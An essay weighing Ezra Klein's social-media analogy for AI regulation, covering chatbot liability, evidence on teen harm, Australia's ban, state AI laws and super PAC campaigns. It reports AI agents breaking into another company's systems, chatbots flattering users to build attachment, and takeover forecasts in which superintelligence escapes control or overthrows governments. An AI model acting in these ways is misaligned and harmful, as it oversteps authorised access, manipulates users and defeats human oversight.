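Chatbots can keep teenagers up late as social media does, but they generate their own text instead of showing other people's posts. This difference affects legal liability. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* reports that legal experts largely agree Section 230 will not protect chatbots as it protects social media. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee said the law's text plainly excludes the output of ChatGPT or Claude, but asked Congress to confirm this because courts have stretched the law beyond its wording before. Brown (2026), however, argues in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that excluding AI from the law could hold back innovation and deprive people of useful tools.

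This makes Klein's comparison less exact and his proposal easier to carry out. The "carve-out" for social media that he complained about in 2023 is a privilege that AI companies probably do not have. Congress could hold them responsible without repealing anything, as long as it did not grant them immunity.

People also use chatbots for many more purposes than they use feeds. Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) discussed this in *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, an October 2025 podcast episode from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. None of them was responding to Klein. David Sullivan, who heads an industry partnership on online safety, said that laws usually define social media by the content users share with one another, and treat search engines separately. AI companions fall somewhere between the two. Sullivan doubted that the Kids Online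 Safety Act, the best-known bill on children and social media, would have dealt with chatbots if Congress had passed it a year or two earlier. Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, added that only 1.9% of ChatGPT use involved companionship or emotional reliance, according to OpenAI. He thought it wrong to treat all AI as if it were a companion.

Ravi Iyer, a psychologist of technology who used to work at Meta, replied that 1.9% of 700 million users is still a lot of people. That would be about 13 million, but the calculation is rough because Frazier's figure was a share of uses, not users, and it leaves out companion apps. Iyer's better point was about incentives, since social media and AI companies both try to get people to use their products more. When a friend of his asked a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas, it praised his question. Psychologists create intimacy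 between strangers in a laboratory by having them express liking and share stories about themselves, and Iyer said chatbots learn to do the same. He called the belief that more use always means more value the "original sin of social media." He also thought a law could set limits for children even while much about the products remains unknown.

Iyer also described a lesson from Meta that Klein has not used. The company first tried to write rules about which posts were unacceptable, but people kept finding ways to hurt each other without breaking them. A comment such as "nice sweater" can be bullying if everyone at school understands the joke. Meta then began to change the design, for example by limiting how many strangers a new user could contact. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against designing chatbots to foster attachment, which would probably be more useful than a list of forbidden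 sentences. Sullivan warned that such a rule could become a checklist, with companies boasting that they have no infinite scroll while finding other ways to keep people hooked.

Klein's case for protecting children survives these differences fairly well, because it depends on what an AI companion does to a child, not on who wrote the words. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* goes further, arguing that companions pose risks similar to, and potentially greater than, those of social media, and that the country should not regulate them as it has regulated information technology. The practical difficulty is writing a definition that does not include every chatbot. The revised CHAT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from July 2026, makes progress on this, and ITIF praises it for sorting chatbots into tiers and distinguishing companions from general assistants.

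Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a broader challenge in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them, and getting people and companies to use those products, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A better model does not change a hospital until somebody builds a reliable product from it and the hospital reorganizes its work, so they expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

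Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should try to reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing and build resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. They argue against drastic measures that assume superhuman AI will be hard to control. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they say, such measures would make things much worse, and the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. They consider this outcome the most likely, but not certain. The essay was not a reply to Klein, though he later called it "extremely influential" when he introduced Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show.

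If these critics are right about the speed, Klein's warning about entrenchment is less urgent. His idea of an interpretability standard strict enough to rule out the major systems of 2023 also looks like the kind of drastic measure they oppose. But hiring experts and practicing on smaller problems would add to resilience.

But AI can spread quickly among individuals even if hospitals and factories change slowly. Brookings notes that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and a lonely 14-year-old can start using an AI companion without reorganizing anything. Social media was also a normal technology by this definition, yet MySpace reached a million monthly users in 2004 and Facebook reached a billion in 2012, according to ITIF. A technology can therefore become hard to regulate within eight years, even if it takes decades to transform the economy.

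### Mistakes that nobody can correct

All these arguments assume that a society can correct its mistakes with AI, as schools did when they restricted phones they had once allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wants to stop the development of more powerful systems, denies that this would work with a machine smarter than people. *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* includes a clip in which he argues to Klein that such a system will get what it most wants, that this will not be humans living happily ever after, and that we will therefore die. He was not discussing social media, but if he is right, the comparison is much too reassuring, because people would not survive to correct the mistake.

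Some people who fear losing control of AI accept the comparison. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, made it to Canadian members of Parliament, according to openparliament.ca. He said that social media companies had developed their technology too quickly for governments to react and had lobbied to slow governments' response, and that AI companies were now following the same "playbook."

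Klein gave Yudkowsky's side two answers in December 2025. First, he did not believe "at the moment" in a fast takeoff, in which an AI begins to improve itself one night and has become a "machine god" by morning, or has secretly worked out over six months how to become one. He thought this scenario relied on too many assumptions and ignored how much friction there is in the world. He was more worried about gradual disempowerment over perhaps 20 to 40 years. Second, he argued for starting with hand weights, because there is no world in which "we do nothing and then all of a sudden we do everything."

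A year later, the first answer looks weaker. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster Klein follows for views from inside the AI world, had argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends the view that AI will come to improve itself, and he expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2030.

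Even people who disagree about the odds now take seriously something close to what Klein dismissed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an "intelligence explosion" that would, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil put it at around 20% and did not expect full automation until about 2040.

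Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed about the near term. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could become too capable for people to compete with or control. That undercuts Klein's point about friction, since much of the dangerous progress could happen before the system has to deal with the outside world.

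These are personal estimates, and they differ widely. But even a takeoff lasting a year or two could defeat Klein's plan, because it would leave little time for a government whose only experience governing AI was with children's chatbots.

His second answer is stronger. Yudkowsky's remedy, a halt to development, would need governments that understand the technology, can check what the labs are doing and have public support. The United States will not get such a government by ignoring smaller problems. Failures so far have also left time to respond. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and by September voters were questioning their representative about it. Klein himself has kept returning to the larger dangers. Introducing The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), he said he was struck by how afraid Gates seemed that society is not ready for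 the consequences of what it is building.

The weak point in Klein's plan is the order of its steps. Christiano wants the labs to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during development. Klein's list included testing new models and checking whether the labs are secure against Chinese spies. Even at Erdil's odds of one in five, those measures should not have to wait until the country has practiced on easier problems.

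## The evidence on social media's harms and on the timing of AI law

The case for acting early on AI depends on whether social media did harm that an earlier law could have prevented, and whether AI law is on course to arrive just as late. Researchers have argued about the first question for more than a decade, but the second can mostly be answered by comparing dates.

### Harm to young people

For the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) invited Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch to set out the case against social media, then asked other researchers for further perspective. Haidt and Rausch argue two separate claims. The first is that social media is not reasonably safe for children, by the kind of standard one might apply to a toy. The second is that it contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among teenagers in many Western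 countries in the 2010s. They draw on surveys, internal company documents, studies that follow teenagers over time, and experiments. They call the evidence overwhelming for direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and compelling for indirect ones such as depression.

Whether social media is safe matters more for the law than whether it explains national trends in harm, because a regulator can take a dangerous toy off the shelves without proving that it explains the national trend in injuries.

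Haidt's scientific critics mostly dispute the size of the effect and its direction. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small or mixed ones. She thinks teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the apps did no harm. Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, helped produce the skeptics' best-known finding, cited in the 2025 review *Connected but at Risk*, that digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That figure covers all digital technology and averages boys with girls, so it could hide a larger effect of social media on some teenagers.

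*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 study, surveyed 1,195 young people in Melbourne every year. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to report high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. The difference was 6.3 per 100 teenagers, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 9.9, and the estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Most of the variation in teenagers' moods has other causes, but six more in every hundred would be a lot of teenagers in a large country. The study measured use before symptoms, which partly answers Odgers, but it could not rule out that the heavy users differed in some way nobody recorded.

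Experiments deal with that problem by choosing at random who quits. In the largest, reported by Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025), people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group did so for only the first week. According to Northeastern University, the researchers recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. Quitting Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant once the researchers correct for testing several hypotheses. The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, as Haidt would expect, but the Facebook effect came from people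 over 35.

Smaller trials find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a 2025 analysis, combined 10 randomized trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to leave the middle person with fewer symptoms than about 60% of people. Participants in such trials know that they have cut back and may expect to feel better, which probably inflates the result.

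All these experiments could miss harm because they take one person off Instagram and leave that person's friends on it. If a teenager suffers because social life has moved to the app, quitting alone may make things worse, while a whole school quitting together might help a lot. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, offers some evidence for this in the *World Happiness Report*. Many young people would demand a significant sum to stop using Instagram and TikTok, but would also pay to eliminate both from their community. In a sample of US college students, most wished that social media platforms did not exist. These findings support Klein's claim that use is a poor guide to what people want, and would do so even if nobody were depressed.

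The international data do not fit well with Haidt's historical claim. Young people's well-being has fallen in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, but in most of the world it has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common there. A 2022 survey of more than 270,000 teenagers in 47 countries found that girls in Western Europe who used social media for over seven hours a day rated their lives almost a full point lower, out of 10, than girls who used it for less than an hour. For boys outside Western Europe, the difference was close to zero. A sense of belonging at school mattered much more. In the UK and Ireland, its association with girls' life satisfaction was four times as large as that of social media use. *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Lien and Feng, 2026) pooled 59 studies with 547,697 participants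 and found no significant differences by region or gender, so the regional and gender differences in the survey are uncertain.

In Latin America, platforms built for keeping in touch with people were associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be associated with less. This fits Klein's account of algorithmic media, but the Happier Lives Institute (2026) notes that most of the report's evidence is correlational or concerns internet use in general.

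Experts can disagree this much partly because they read different studies. Przybylski and Lloyd-Hurwitz examined three high-profile reports on social media and adolescents that reached different conclusions. The reports cited similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources.

On balance, the studies make it likely that heavy social media use harms some teenagers, probably younger ones most, and that the average effect is small. They do not show that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health.

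### Polarization

The evidence that social media drives political hostility is weaker than the evidence on mood. In the political results of their experiment, reported in 2024, Allcott and colleagues found that six weeks without Facebook or Instagram had effects close to zero on how far apart people's views were and how much they disliked the other party. But a 2025 experiment in *Science* by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that changing the feed itself had an effect. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to change how often 1,256 users of X saw posts hostile to democracy or the other party. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. Both experiments were short, and neither could test Klein's claim that Twitter changed politicians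 and journalists.

### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries found against social media companies in 2026. In one case, in Los Angeles, a young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and Google liable for harming her health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million. The judge let the verdict stand in June. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

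New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of exposing children to sexual predators and misleading the public about how safe its apps were.

Neither verdict settles the scientific dispute. A civil jury decides whether a company more likely than not wronged a particular person or broke a particular law. It does not estimate Instagram's effect on the average 14-year-old. An app with almost no average effect could still have badly hurt one user, and jurors can be wrong about what caused a person's depression.

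The Los Angeles case matters more for the argument about law. The plaintiff challenged the design of the services instead of users' posts, a way around Section 230 that didn't require repealing the exemption. Some of the liability Klein wants may therefore have been available all along, though a jury didn't apply it until 2026 and an appeals court may still reject it.

### What a late law can do

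Australia is the most direct test of a strong rule adopted late. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, has surveyed more than 4,000 people for an ongoing two-year study, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). In the first results, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% between December and March, and the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%.

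Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reported that after Australia banned under-16s from social media, most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about their use. A separate study in the *British Medical Journal*, summarized in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms after three months. About two-thirds of the participants had encountered an age check, which often just asked their age. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account.

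These early results measure use but not yet mental health. The regulator blames the companies' weak age checks and is investigating five platforms, so stricter enforcement could change the results. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the eSafety study also looked at a possible side effect, children's use of AI chatbots, which did not change significantly.

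If the same law had passed in 2008, far fewer children would have had accounts to lose or friends to follow onto the apps. But nobody could have checked a child's age from a photograph, and lawmakers would have had almost none of the research described above. ITIF's doubt that they would have written a good law is therefore reasonable for a ban. It is less convincing for liability, because a company can have a duty to act on what its staff discover even if legislators know nothing about the product.

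### Two calendars

The dates below start when each product opened to the general public. Facebook began letting anyone aged 13 or over join in September 2006, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Rule | Date | Time since public opening |
|---|---|---|
| **Social media** | | |
| US children's privacy law (COPPA) passes | October 1998 | 8 years before |
| California passes a design code for children's online services; a court blocks it a year later | September 2022 | 16 years |
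| Australia's under-16 rule takes effect | December 2025 | 19 years |
| **AI** | | |
| New York's law on AI companions takes effect | November 2025 | 3 years |
| California's SB 53 (frontier AI) and SB 243 (AI companions) take effect | January 2026 | 3 years, 1 month |
| New York's RAISE Act (frontier AI) takes effect | January 2027 | 4 years, 1 month |

By this measure, AI law is arriving much sooner. Both companion laws require companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind people that they are not talking to a human. California's also lets people sue if a violation harms them. SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Under the RAISE Act, they will have 72 hours to report incidents. Europe's AI Act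 came into force even earlier, in August 2024.

COPPA shows that the government did not entirely ignore the early internet. Congress passed it when Mark Zuckerberg was 14. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and it is the main reason social media platforms set their minimum age at 13. But for services aimed at a general audience, the requirement applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a child. A company that asked for a birth date and accepted the answer was mostly safe, so the law gave companies a reason not to find out users' real ages. An early law can therefore fail because of one badly chosen phrase, and Congress has not changed this one in 28 years.

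Counting in years also makes AI law look more prompt than it was, because people took up chatbots much faster than social media. ChatGPT had about 700 million users by the fall of 2025, when the first of these laws took effect. Facebook reached that size in 2011. By number of users, the first American rules for chatbots came at about the stage Facebook had reached five years after it opened to the public. That is not early, though it is still much earlier than the real laws on social media and children.

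The state laws on frontier AI are also mild. They mostly require companies to document their safety practices and report what goes wrong, and they set no standard that a model must meet before release.

### Congress

No federal law governs frontier AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in September. Much of the fight has been over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a smaller version of the idea, proposed in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators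 were drafting a bill in September that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. That is close to the standard Klein described in 2023.

By early December, the proposed terms had become more favorable to the states. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, nearly six years after ChatGPT's release. In *What the Blue Wave Means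 for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC, gave Klein's warning about entrenchment a public test in 2026. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws, and as a super PAC it may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that it had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. About 99% of the money came from four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Citation Needed points out that an affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

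Its main target was Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026). On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so his victory was less of a win for the industry than it looks. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first wins in a competitive race, but Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million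 proxy war*, puts the spending for him at $19 million, much of it from Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

The attack ads may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and we can't know how Bores would have done without the ads. It is also unclear whether voters were choosing based on AI. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance.

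The group did worse in the general election. Its two affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

None of this rules out the effect Bores warned about. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what will happen if they lead a push for regulation without the industry. If it works, some legislators will quietly decide not to write a bill, and no one will be able to tell from election results how many did. There is at least one counterexample. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the super PACs' money and won his state Senate race.

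The contest also differed from what Klein feared in 2023 because the industry was on both sides. That gives candidates who want to regulate AI a way to survive an attack, but it could leave them dependent on one AI company for protection from another's investors. Lasher, whom neither side had paid to elect, told both on the night he won that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you."
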